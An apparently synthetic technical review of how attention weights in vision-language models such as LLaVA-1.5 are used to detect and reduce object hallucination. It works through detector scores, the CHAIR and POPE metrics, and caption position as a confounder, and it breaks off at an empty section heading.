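# Attention Patterns as a Warning of Ungrounded Answers in Vision-Language Models, and Decoding Methods That Penalise Them

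## How a vision-language model uses an image, and how its errors are counted

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image as well as text and answers in text. Asked to describe a photograph of a kitchen, for example, it writes a description word by word. The description is usually fluent and mostly correct, but sometimes it names an object that is not in the picture. Researchers call this error object hallucination. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had six open models caption 5,000 photographs. The share of checked objects that were absent from the picture ranged from 15 per cent for Gemma 4 to 26 per cent for the older InstructBLIP.

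A hallucinated word lacks grounding, meaning that it does not depend on image content that would justify it. Grounding is hard to observe directly, but the model's attention weights, which show how strongly each generated word draws on each part of the input, seem to reflect it. Many researchers therefore treat these weights as a warning sign. Some also change how the model chooses its words. *OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) penalises reliance on a few earlier text tokens, and *DAMRO* (Gong, Ming and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the influence of certain background patches.

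### From photograph to image tokens

Most of this research examines LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). The model combines an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model called Vicuna. It first converts the kitchen photograph to a square of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder is a Vision Transformer, a design introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It divides an image of height H and width W into HW/P² square patches of side P. LLaVA-1.5 uses patches of 14 pixels a side, which gives a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches.

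Each patch starts as a list of 588 colour values (14 × 14 pixels, three colours). A learned linear map turns the list into a vector, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence to serve as a summary of the whole image. The encoder's layers then mix information between patches, so the output vector for the kitchen tap also contains some information about the sink below it.

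These vectors are still in the encoder's format. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the first LLaVA, which uses a single matrix W to convert the encoder's output Z into vectors H = WZ of the same size as the language model's word vectors. They trained W alone at first, then W and the language model together, and left the encoder unchanged throughout. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network. Both versions produce a sequence of image tokens, one for each patch, which the language model handles as it handles words.

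Other models use different numbers of image tokens. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 compress the picture into 32. InternVL3.5 starts from 448 by 448 pixels and merges each block of four tokens into one, leaving 256, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). An attention score that adds up or compares weights on image tokens may therefore need a different threshold for each model.

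### From tokens to the next word

The language model receives the image tokens, the user's request and whatever it has written so far as one sequence, which it passes through a stack of layers. An output layer then converts the final vector at the last position into a raw score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, which can be a whole word or a piece of one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The image enters only at the start, and every later token can use it only through attention.

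The logit lens is a research tool that passes a vector from an intermediate layer through the output layer, as if the calculation had ended there, and reads off the most probable word. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied it to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The resulting words had little to do with the patches in layers 5 to 18 but matched them in layers 19 to 26.

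### How a layer computes attention

Both the encoder and the language model are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for machine translation. In each layer, learned matrices turn every token's vector into three others. The query works like a search term, the key like an index entry, and the value is the content that a match delivers. The attention weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

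$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $q_i$ is the query of token *i*, $k_j$ the key of token *j*, and $d_k$ the length of these vectors. This is the softmax function applied to scaled dot products. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$ keeps long vectors from producing such large products that nearly all the weight lands on one token. The sum stops at *i* because the language model blocks attention to later positions. The layer then adds up the values of all the tokens, each multiplied by its weight.

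Suppose a sequence has three tokens: an image token for a patch that shows the sink, an image token for a patch of bare wall, and the text token "a". The model must choose a noun next. The query of "a" is (2, 0, 2, 0), so $d_k = 4$ and $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sink patch | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
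| wall patch | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| "a" | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The three weights form one row of the attention matrix and add up to 1. The two image tokens together receive 0.91, a sum called the image attention mass in this report. The row belongs to "a", the last token so far, because the model predicts the noun from that position.

A real layer runs many such calculations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned matrices. Vicuna-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 rows of attention weights for every word it generates. Reducing these to a single number per word requires choosing which rows to use and how to combine them.

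Each row of attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to distribute its full weight even when no token matches its query well. The weight then often concentrates on an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention despite carrying little relevant content. Huang and colleagues found such sinks at full stops and quotation marks in the generated text. In image encoders, they occur on patches of plain background. A large weight alone is therefore weak evidence that a token supplied anything useful.

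### The absent microwave

Suppose the photographed kitchen contains a refrigerator, an oven and a sink, but no microwave, and the model has written "The kitchen has a refrigerator, an oven and a". The language model learned from a great deal of ordinary text, in which "microwave" is a very likely next word. Its tendency to continue with what usually follows, whatever the image shows, is called the language prior. If the image tokens contribute little at this step, the language prior determines the next word, and the model writes "microwave".

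Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, found the same pattern in earlier captioning systems. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which model's predictions better matched the captioner's mistakes. In one example, a captioner mentioned a fork that was not in the image of a plate of broccoli. The image-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the words-only model predicted fork, spoon and bowl. Systems that hallucinated more also tended to make errors closer to the words-only predictions.

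Many of the objects that vision-language models invent are ones that commonly appear alongside objects in the image. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) examined four models on images that contained a dining table. Of the objects the models invented in these images, 56 to 66 per cent were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs. Counts like these don't show whether an error came from a verbal habit or a visual mistake, such as taking a toaster oven for a microwave.

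Chen and colleagues used a more direct test. They gave the model its own finished caption with a blank grey image and checked which word it predicted at the position of the hallucinated word. If it predicted the same word, it could produce the error without the picture, so they classed the error as language-based. The remaining errors are mostly, but perhaps not all, visual.

Researchers in this field hope that attention will differ between words a model produces from learned associations and words it bases on the image. "Sink" should come with substantial attention to the patches that show the sink. If the image contains no microwave, "microwave" should come with less attention to the image, or with attention scattered over irrelevant patches. Gong and colleagues give two examples consistent with this. When LLaVA-1.5 correctly wrote "plant", its attention fell on the plant, but when it wrote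 "clock" for a scene without one, its attention fell mainly on a few background patches. Jiang and colleagues report a statistical difference in the middle layers, where words for real objects come with more attention to the image than words for hallucinated ones.

However, a word can be grounded in the image even when it gives the image tokens very little attention weight. The request and the earlier words come after the image in the sequence, so they already contain image content from the lower layers, and a later word can get that content from them.

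### Choosing among the candidates

The decoding method, which turns the model's probabilities into text, is chosen separately and also affects hallucination. Suppose that after "an oven and a" the model gives "microwave" a probability of 0.40 and "sink" 0.35. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "microwave".

Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would write "microwave" in 40 per cent of runs. It also occasionally picks a very unlikely token, which two common variants limit. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 0.9.

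Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, extends each, and retains those with the best accumulated scores. If "microwave" has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.5, while "sink" has probability 0.35 and its best continuation 0.8, the two-token probabilities are 0.20 and 0.28, and the text with "sink" moves ahead. Beam search uses the photograph only through these probabilities, yet Rohrbach and colleagues found that it generally lowered hallucination in their captioners. The effect is uneven in newer models. Huang and colleagues found that switching from greedy decoding to beam search cut the share of hallucinated objects in InstructBLIP's long captions from 23.7 to 15.8 per cent, but only from 14.7 to 13.9 per cent in LLaVA-1.5's. A correction built on beam search therefore needs to be compared with plain beam search.

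### Counting hallucinated objects in captions

The standard measure for captions is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a model captions four kitchen photographs and mentions 12 objects in all. One caption contains an invented microwave, another contains an invented cup and an invented bowl, and the other two contain no invented objects. CHAIR_i is 3/12, or 25 per cent, and CHAIR_s is 2/4, or 50 per cent. Lower is better for both. The OPERA paper swaps the two formulas, although the figures in its tables evidently follow the original definitions.

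A program decides which objects count as hallucinated by turning each word of the caption into its singular, looking it up in a list of synonyms ("player" becomes "person"), and comparing the result with the objects outlined in MSCOCO and those mentioned in captions that people wrote for the same image. CHAIR covers only 80 object types, which include microwaves but not kettles, so an invented kettle doesn't affect a model's score. Wrong colours, numbers and positions don't affect it either. String matching also produces false alarms. Chen and colleagues removed "orange" from their main analysis because the program kept counting the colour as the fruit.

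Caption length strongly affects the scores. When Huang and colleagues limited LLaVA-1.5 to 64 new tokens, 20.6 per cent of its greedy captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 45.0 per cent at a limit of 512. The wording of the prompt also matters, partly because it affects caption length. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", CHAIR_s rose from 32.7 to 62.7 per cent and the average caption grew from about 64 to 91 words. InstructBLIP stayed below 4 per cent with both prompts, writing captions of about eight words. A method that shortens a model's captions can therefore improve its CHAIR score without making it better at recognising objects. Recent papers such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) ask for a detailed description and use the 512-token limit, which makes their setups more alike but does not make the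 captions equal in length.

### Yes-or-no questions and detector scores

Li and colleagues devised POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, to avoid these difficulties. It uses questions such as "Is there a microwave in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen in one of three settings: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or, in the adversarial setting, from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture. Each setting has six questions for each of 500 images, which makes 9,000 questions in total. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an extended version with 27,000 questions across three datasets.

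POPE's main figure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that answers "yes" to every question has a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, which gives an F1 of 66.7. The first LLaVA came close to this in the adversarial setting, where it answered "yes" to 99 per cent of the questions and had an F1 of 67.0 and an accuracy of 50.8 per cent. A change in how readily a model answers "yes" can therefore change its POPE scores even when it distinguishes present from absent objects no better than before. POPE also tests very short answers, in which the model has no earlier sentences of its own to continue from.

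CHAIR and POPE evaluate the model, while a detector, such as an attention score that flags suspicious words, is usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated item above a randomly chosen correct one. For example, if a detector gives two hallucinated words suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct words 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the hallucinated word scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5, however rare hallucinations are.

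That independence from frequency can make a detector look better than it is when most objects are real, because even a low false-alarm rate across many correct words may produce more false alarms than caught hallucinations. Chen and colleagues therefore also report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Its chance level is the share of hallucinated items, so an AUPRC of 0.30 would be well above chance for Gemma 4 but barely above it for InstructBLIP.

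## Turning attention weights into a hallucination score

To flag a suspicious word, a detector has to reduce the model's many attention weights to one number that can be compared with a threshold. Researchers have tried measuring how much attention the image receives, how that attention spreads over the image, and what pattern it forms across heads. Some scores are plain formulas, while others need a classifier trained on words already labelled as real or hallucinated. The trained detectors generally do better, which makes it hard to tell how much of their performance comes from the attention measure itself.

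### The amount of attention on the image

The simplest score is the image attention mass. Jiang and colleagues call it the visual attention ratio, and for head *h* in layer *ℓ* they define it as

$$\text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_k^{(\ell,h)}(a_k,i)$$

where $y_k$ is the *k*-th generated token, *n* is the number of image tokens, and $a_k$ is the last position before $y_k$, from which the model predicts it. They then average over the *H* heads of each layer and add up layers 5 to 18, which gives the summed visual attention ratio, or SVAR:

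$$\text{SVAR}_{5-18}(y_k)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{\ell=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y_k)$$

Each of the 14 layers contributes at most 1, so SVAR lies between 0 and 14. Jiang and colleagues chose these layers because attention to the image is steadily high there and the logit lens does not yet turn the image tokens into matching words. They take this to mean the model is still collecting visual information. They admit the boundaries are partly subjective, and they used layers 3 to 13 for Shikra and 3 to 14 for MiniGPT-4.

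To test the score, Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 MSCOCO photographs, which yielded 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object words. The average SVAR was 1.70 for the real words and 1.25 for the hallucinated ones. Averaged over the 14 layers, these are about 12 and 9 per cent of a head's attention, so rather little attention goes to the image even when the model names an object correctly. With so many words, the difference is clearly statistically significant, but it is only about 0.9 standard deviations, and the two groups overlap considerably. The AUROC was 0.74. They also report an average precision of 0.88, but they count real words as the positive class, so a random score would reach about 0.70.

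On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SVAR beat an earlier detector, internal confidence, by almost nine points of AUROC. Internal confidence is the highest probability that the logit lens gives the object word at any image token in any layer. The two detectors performed about equally on Shikra, whose heads give roughly half of their attention to the image in nearly every layer. Shikra's average SVAR over 11 layers was 5.86 for real words and 5.43 for hallucinated ones, a much smaller proportional gap than on LLaVA.

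Averaging over heads also discards a lot of information. When Jiang and colleagues trained a small neural network on the 448 separate values (14 layers of 32 heads) instead of their sum, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.90. The middle layers stand out when the weights are summed, but the choice of layers hardly mattered for the trained network. Its AUROC was 0.896 with layers 0 to 4, 0.903 with all 32 layers, and 0.843 with the last five, the weakest group.

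Jiang and colleagues also looked at where individual heads attend. In one street scene, the heads attended to different parts of a real bus for the word "bus", but to several unrelated objects for "people", which the model had hallucinated. They suggest that the word's vector then mixes features of several things, and the later layers process the mixture as if it were an object. This is plausible, but their evidence is heat maps for selected examples, and they did not measure disagreement between heads over the whole set of words.

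### The amount of attention on the model's own text

The weights in a row add up to 1, so a word that draws less on the image has to draw more on something else. That can be the marker that opens the sequence, the user's request, or the text the model has already written. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, argue that the model's own text is the best place to look. They call this text the "prelim", and their Prelim Attention Score is

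$$s_{\text{prel}}(y_k)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=m+1}^{k-1}A^{(\ell,h)}(k,j)$$

Here *k* is the position of the object word in the whole sequence and *m* is the number of input tokens, so the inner sum covers everything the model wrote before the word. A high score counts as a warning. The calculation needs no training and no extra run of the model, and by default it uses only the first layer, layer 0.

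The reasoning behind the score starts from mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an image *v*, a request *t* and the earlier text $y_{<k}$, it is

$$I(v;Y_k\mid y_{<k},t)=H(Y_k\mid y_{<k},t)-H(Y_k\mid y_{<k},v,t)$$

where *H* now stands for entropy, the uncertainty of a probability distribution. If the model is equally unsure of the next word with and without the photograph, the photograph contributed nothing. To estimate what the model would predict without knowing the photograph, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues average its predictions over a fixed set of other images, one for each object class in the dataset. For MSCOCO that means 80 additional runs, far too many for practical use, and they offer PAS as the cheap substitute.

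PAS detected hallucinations better than the entropy difference it approximates. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and MSCOCO, PAS reached an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.717 for the entropy difference and 0.766 for its best variant, which compares the object word's logit with and without the right image. Over three models and two datasets, PAS averaged 0.850 and the logit variant 0.822, although the logit variant did better on MiniGPT-4. PAS may simply be less noisy than the entropy difference, but it may also be picking up something other than dependence on the image.

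The use of layer 0 makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. When that layer computes its weights, the text tokens have not yet exchanged any information. The weights therefore depend only on the words in the sequence, their positions, and what the image tokens contained when they left the connecting network. They can't reflect whether later layers use the image or rely on word patterns learned in training. PAS also tends to rise and SVAR to fall as the caption gets longer, so a word's position alone can shift both scores.

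### How the attention spreads over the picture

A total says nothing about where the attention goes. A word could collect a respectable amount by taking a little from every patch, including bare wall. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, start from the idea that a real object occupies some particular region, and that its name should therefore come with attention concentrated there. Their Attention Dispersion Score, or ADS, takes several steps to compute:

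1. Average the weights on each image patch over all the heads of a layer.
2. Keep the top 10 per cent of patches as the foreground, about 58 of LLaVA's 576.
3. Join foreground patches that touch, including diagonally, and discard very small groups, which are likely to be attention sinks.
4. Add up the weights in the remaining groups to get the foreground mass *m*.
5. Rescale the weights on the other 90 per cent of patches, the background, so that they add up to 1, and compute their entropy.

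The entropy, divided by its maximum, and the final score are

$$\hat H=\frac{-\sum_{p}E(p)\log E(p)}{\log|P|}\qquad \text{ADS}=(1-m)\,\hat H$$

where *E(p)* is the rescaled weight of background patch *p* and |*P*| is the number of patches. $\hat H$ is close to 1 when the background attention is spread evenly and 0 when it all lies on one patch. A high ADS is a sign of hallucination.

ADS depends on the amount of attention more than its name suggests. The formula computes *m* from the raw weights, so *m* cannot exceed the image attention mass, and a word with little attention on the image gets a high score wherever that attention falls. The 10 per cent limit also works poorly for large objects. A refrigerator that fills a quarter of the picture covers 144 patches, and at least 86 of them would be counted as background.

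The companion score, Cross-modal Grounding Consistency (CGC), uses cosine similarity rather than attention. It compares the word's vector in a given layer with the vector of every image token and averages the highest 5 per cent of the similarities. If the object is really in the image, the word's vector should closely resemble those of at least a few patches. In this respect CGC is similar to methods that use the logit lens to read the attended patches as words.

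Nguyen and colleagues compute both scores in every layer and train a classifier on them, using labels from GPT-4o. On MSCOCO captions, the best version reached an AUROC of 0.88 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.94 for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. The improvement over SVAR is less clear. A trained version of SVAR scored 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.68 on Qwen in their main comparison, but 0.85 and 0.88 in a supplementary test. Adding ADS and CGC to this stronger version raised the AUROC by 2 to 4 points, which is probably the fairer estimate of what the two scores contribute.

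The classifier also did worse on short answers. On POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 3,339 right answers and 217 wrong ones. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.41 for the wrong answers. SVAR's AUROC was 0.37, worse than chance, so it tended to rank right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

### Entropy over objects instead of patches

Entropy over patches is flawed because it can be high even when the model attends only to the right object. Suppose the model names the refrigerator and spreads its image attention evenly over the refrigerator's 144 patches, out of 576 in the image. The normalised entropy is log 144 / log 576, or 0.78, which looks scattered. Several small cups on different shelves would cause the same problem.

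Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, therefore group the patches first. A separate model, Mask2Former, divides the picture into labelled regions, and each patch takes the label that covers most of it. They rescale the word's attention so that its weights on the image add up to 1, total it for each label *c*, and compute the entropy over the labels:

$$\text{SAE}=-\frac{1}{\log|C|}\sum_{c\in C}p(c)\log p(c)$$

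The attention on the refrigerator now has an entropy of 0. A word with focused attention may still draw very little on the image, so they combine this measure with the image attention mass *M* in a reliability score, $R=M(1-\text{SAE})$, and treat a low score as the warning. They calculate *R* for each head and average it over the middle layers, 11 to 22 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Suppose the kitchen photograph has four labelled regions, and one head gives the image a total attention weight of 0.30 for "sink", which is in the photograph, and the same total for "microwave", which isn't.

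| Region | Weight for "sink" | Rescaled | Weight for "microwave" | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sink | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| oven | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| refrigerator | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| wall | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Image attention mass | 0.30 | | 0.30 | |
| Normalised entropy | 0.31 | | 0.92 | |
| Reliability score | 0.21 | | 0.02 | |

SVAR would score the two words alike, while the reliability score for "sink" is about nine times as high. The example assumes that the model produced "microwave" from learned associations. If it had mistaken the oven for a microwave, its attention would probably have concentrated on the oven, giving low entropy. Low entropy indicates that the attention has a clear target, but the word can still be the wrong name for it.

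In practice the gain was small. Song and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 1,000 MSCOCO photographs and obtained an AUROC of 0.766 for the 7B version, against 0.749 for the visual attention ratio, and 0.757 against 0.747 for the 13B version. A segmentation model is a lot to add for one or two points, particularly since one that can label the objects in a kitchen could also be used to check directly for a microwave. Song and colleagues did not compare their results with such a direct check.

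### Sharp local changes in the attention map

Models make some errors even when they attend strongly to the image. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The correct answer was no, but the model answered yes with a probability of 0.58. When they checked its preferred answer at each layer, "yes" had overtaken "no" well before the final layer. The image attention mass was high throughout and peaked in the layer that produced the wrong answer.

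Cao and colleagues look instead at how abruptly attention changes from one patch to the next. They arrange each head's weights on the image tokens in a grid, apply a Laplace operator, and average the size of the result over the heads:

$$E^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left\|K_\Delta * A_{2D}^{(\ell,h)}\right\|_F$$

In its usual form, the operator $K_\Delta$ multiplies a patch's weight by four and subtracts the weights of its four neighbours. A patch with a weight of 0.04 whose neighbours each have a weight of 0.01 gives 0.12, and a patch that matches its neighbours gives 0. The outer bars mean squaring these values, summing them and taking the square root. An attention map with many isolated spikes therefore has higher energy than a smooth one.

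They use the energy to select layers within the model, not to score words, and they report no AUROC. In their example, the wrong answer began to rise at the layer with the highest energy, and the layer with the lowest energy was the only one that ranked the right answer first. They then examined wrong answers on part of MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. The layer with the most image attention favoured the right answer in 7.7 per cent of these cases, and the layer with the lowest energy did so in 43 per cent. The difference is large, but random guessing would be right half the time, so the low-energy layer is hardly reliable.

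The energy also mixes the structure of the attention with its amount, since doubling every weight doubles the energy. For a fixed amount of attention, it is highest when all the attention falls on a single patch and close to zero when the attention is spread evenly over the whole picture. An entropy score would rank these two cases in the opposite order, with the even spread as the more suspicious. Cao and colleagues prove that random fluctuations raise the expected energy of an attention map, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that the fluctuations vary sharply between neighbouring patches.

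The best evidence for the measure comes from a comparison within the paper's own decoding method, which uses the energy to choose a layer and then subtracts part of that layer's token scores. With LLaVA-1.5, choosing the layer by energy lowered the average of the two CHAIR scores from 32.7 to 26.2. Choosing it by entropy gave 28.8, and by image attention mass 30.4.

### Heads that respond in opposite directions

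Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, suspect that averaging over heads is the main problem. For every head, they record the attention mass on the image and the weight on the start-of-sequence token, which serves as an attention sink in many heads. The weight on this sink rises in some heads when nothing in the image is relevant to them, as one would expect if the spare attention went there, but it falls in others.

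Yang and colleagues tested this on photographs containing 180 correctly named objects. Keeping the caption the same, they compared the attention weights when a mask hid the object with those when a mask of the same size hid another area. In one head of layer 31, hiding the object reduced attention to the image from 0.264 to 0.206 and raised the weight on the sink from 0.488 to 0.534. In a head of layer 15, attention to the image stayed the same, but the weight on the sink fell by 0.127, and most of it moved to the object word. They interpret this as language-oriented heads continuing the sentence after the visual evidence has disappeared. The shift in attention weights is well supported, since only the masked area changed, but their account of what these heads do is more speculative.

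Hallucinated words had more weight on the sink in 455 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's heads and less in 569. When Yang and colleagues averaged the sink weights over all heads, these differences cancelled out and the AUROC was 0.504, which is chance. Their detector keeps the heads separate. It combines 1,024 image values, 1,024 sink values and three measures of the model's confidence in a list φ, and computes

$$r=\sigma(w^\top\varphi+b)$$

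where σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *w* holds one positive or negative weight for each entry. They fit these weights on about 4,000 labelled words, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero.

| Input | AUROC, LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|
| Sink weight, averaged over all heads | 0.504 |
| Confidence measures | 0.704 |
| Image attention mass, averaged over all heads | 0.811 |
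| Best single head | 0.826 |
| Best single layer | 0.897 |
| All heads, with separate signed weights | 0.935 |

Detectors fitted separately to six models from the LLaVA, Qwen, InstructBLIP and Shikra families had AUROCs between 0.927 and 0.939. Jiang and colleagues saw a rise from 0.74 to 0.90 when they stopped averaging. Together, these results are good evidence that real and hallucinated words differ more in the pattern of attention across heads than in total attention.

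Some of the improvement, however, comes from the fitting procedure. With the same 2,051 inputs but a more common penalty, which shrinks the weights without setting them to zero, the AUROC was 0.892. A classifier with half as many inputs as training examples easily learns chance patterns in the training set, and the stricter penalty limits this. A detector that used only a word's position in the caption and its object category, without any attention weights, reached 0.794. When Yang and colleagues compared only words matched on position and category, their detector still reached 0.882, so most of its performance doesn't depend on those two features.

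### Weighting attention by its effect on the word

An attention weight records how much of a token's value a head passes on, but not whether this affects the choice of word. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, therefore multiply each weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly the model's loss on the word would respond to a slight change in that weight:

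$$S^{(\ell,h)}=\left|A^{(\ell,h)}\odot\frac{\partial L}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}}\right|$$

Here *L* is the loss, ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, and the bars take the absolute value. A weight of 0.30 with a gradient of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.03, and a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 2 has a saliency of 0.10, so the smaller weight matters more. Zhang and colleagues sum over the heads, rescale each layer, and look at the saliency of the model's earlier output for the next token.

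The paper found that saliency is lower, on average, for the token immediately before a hallucinated token than for the one before a correct token. Over about 12,000 tokens with human labels, the preceding token's saliency averaged 0.472 for correct tokens and 0.193 for hallucinated ones in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The gap was similar in Qwen2-VL-7B (0.664 and 0.355) and InternVL-7B (0.508 and 0.224). The paper concludes that the model hallucinates when its next token depends too little on what it has just written.

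Hoang-Xuan and colleagues found the reverse, that a strong connection to the earlier text is the warning sign. Both results could be true, because PAS adds up the raw first-layer weights on all of the earlier text, whereas the saliency averages measure the influence of a single preceding token. PAS also covers only object names, while Zhang and colleagues describe scoring every generated token. Words such as "of" and "the" are nearly always correct and depend heavily on the word before them, which could raise the average for correct tokens for reasons unrelated to grounding.

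Their figures are also difficult to reconcile with each other. They report that 18 to 28 per cent of tokens with a saliency above 0.9 were hallucinated. But by their own averages and standard deviations, such values lie five to eight standard deviations above the mean for hallucinated tokens, so almost no hallucinated tokens should score that high. Perhaps the two analyses scale the score differently. Zhang and colleagues also weakened the saliency of correct tokens, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 35.6 to 56.0 per cent at the strongest setting. This shows that the model needs its connections to the earlier text, though interfering with attention almost anywhere might do similar damage.

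Computing the gradients requires a backward pass through the model, which adds 30 to 40 per cent to the time per token in the decoding method Zhang and colleagues built on this score. The backward pass also takes so much memory that they could not run the method on models with 72 billion parameters. They also show one failure, in which saliency was high when Qwen2-VL-7B misidentified a traffic cone, and they attribute it to the model being confidently wrong.

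### The scores compared

Differences of a few AUROC points between papers mean little, because the papers used different photographs, prompts and labels. SVAR's AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B ranges from 0.74 to 0.90, depending on who ran the test and whether they trained a classifier.

| Score | What it reads | Trained classifier | Extra computation | Models tested | AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
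| SVAR | Total attention to the image, middle layers | Optional | None | LLaVA-1.5 (7B, 13B), Shikra, MiniGPT-4 | 0.74 (0.90 trained) |
| PAS | Total attention to the model's own text, first layer | No | None | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Shikra, MiniGPT-4 | 0.84 |
| ADS and CGC | Spread of attention over patches; similarity between word and patches | Yes | None | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B | 0.88 |
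| Segmentation-based reliability score | Total attention to the image and its spread over labelled regions | No | Segmentation model | LLaVA-1.5 (7B, 13B) | 0.77 |
| Laplacian energy | Sharp local changes in image attention, by layer | No | None | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL, GLM-4V (within a decoding method) | Not reported |
| Grounding signature | Image and sink attention of every head, plus confidence | Yes | None | Six models from the LLaVA, Qwen, InstructBLIP and Shikra families | 0.935 |
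| Gradient-weighted attention | Influence of the model's own text on the next token | No | Backward pass | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B, InternVL-7B | Not reported |

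## Why a low attention score may only mean that a word comes late

Vision-language models make more mistakes and attend less to the image towards the end of a description. Low attention can therefore look like a sign of hallucination even if it has nothing to do with whether a particular word is right. Position in the description is a confounder, a third factor connected with both the attention score and the error rate.

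### Attention falls while errors become more common

Part of the fall in attention follows from the softmax formula, because every new token adds an exponential to the denominator. Suppose the exponentials of the image tokens add up to 30, and those of the request and the opening marker to 70. The image then receives 30/100, or 0.30, of the attention. After the model has written 100 more tokens with an average exponential of 0.5, the image receives 30/150, or 0.20, although the query matches the image as well as before.

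In *IKOD*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) measured the decline in eight models on 500 MSCOCO photographs. Between the first and the last twentieth of the caption, image attention fell by 26 per cent in InstructBLIP and by 53 to 80 per cent in the other seven models. Hallucinated objects came 5 to 22 percentage points later in the caption than real ones, but received at most 10 per cent less image attention. The gap in image attention between real and hallucinated words is therefore small compared with the gap between early and late ones.

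The error rate rises just as steadily. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) divides 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5 into separate claims. The share of objects that were hallucinated was 4.1 per cent in the first claim, 6.8 per cent in the second, 9.7 per cent in the third and 17.9 per cent from the fourth onwards. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model may infer later objects from those it has already named, or it may name the large, obvious objects first and leave until later the small ones, which are harder to recognise. If the second explanation is right, errors would be more common late in a caption even if attention to the image never fell.

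*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) treats the same pattern as a warning sign. Average attention to the image fell during generation in every model tested, and hallucinated tokens clustered late in the answer, where attention was low. The paper concludes that the model shifts from relying on the image to relying on its language prior. That may well be true, but the clustering alone can't establish it, because correct words in the same late positions also get low attention.

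### How the averages can reverse

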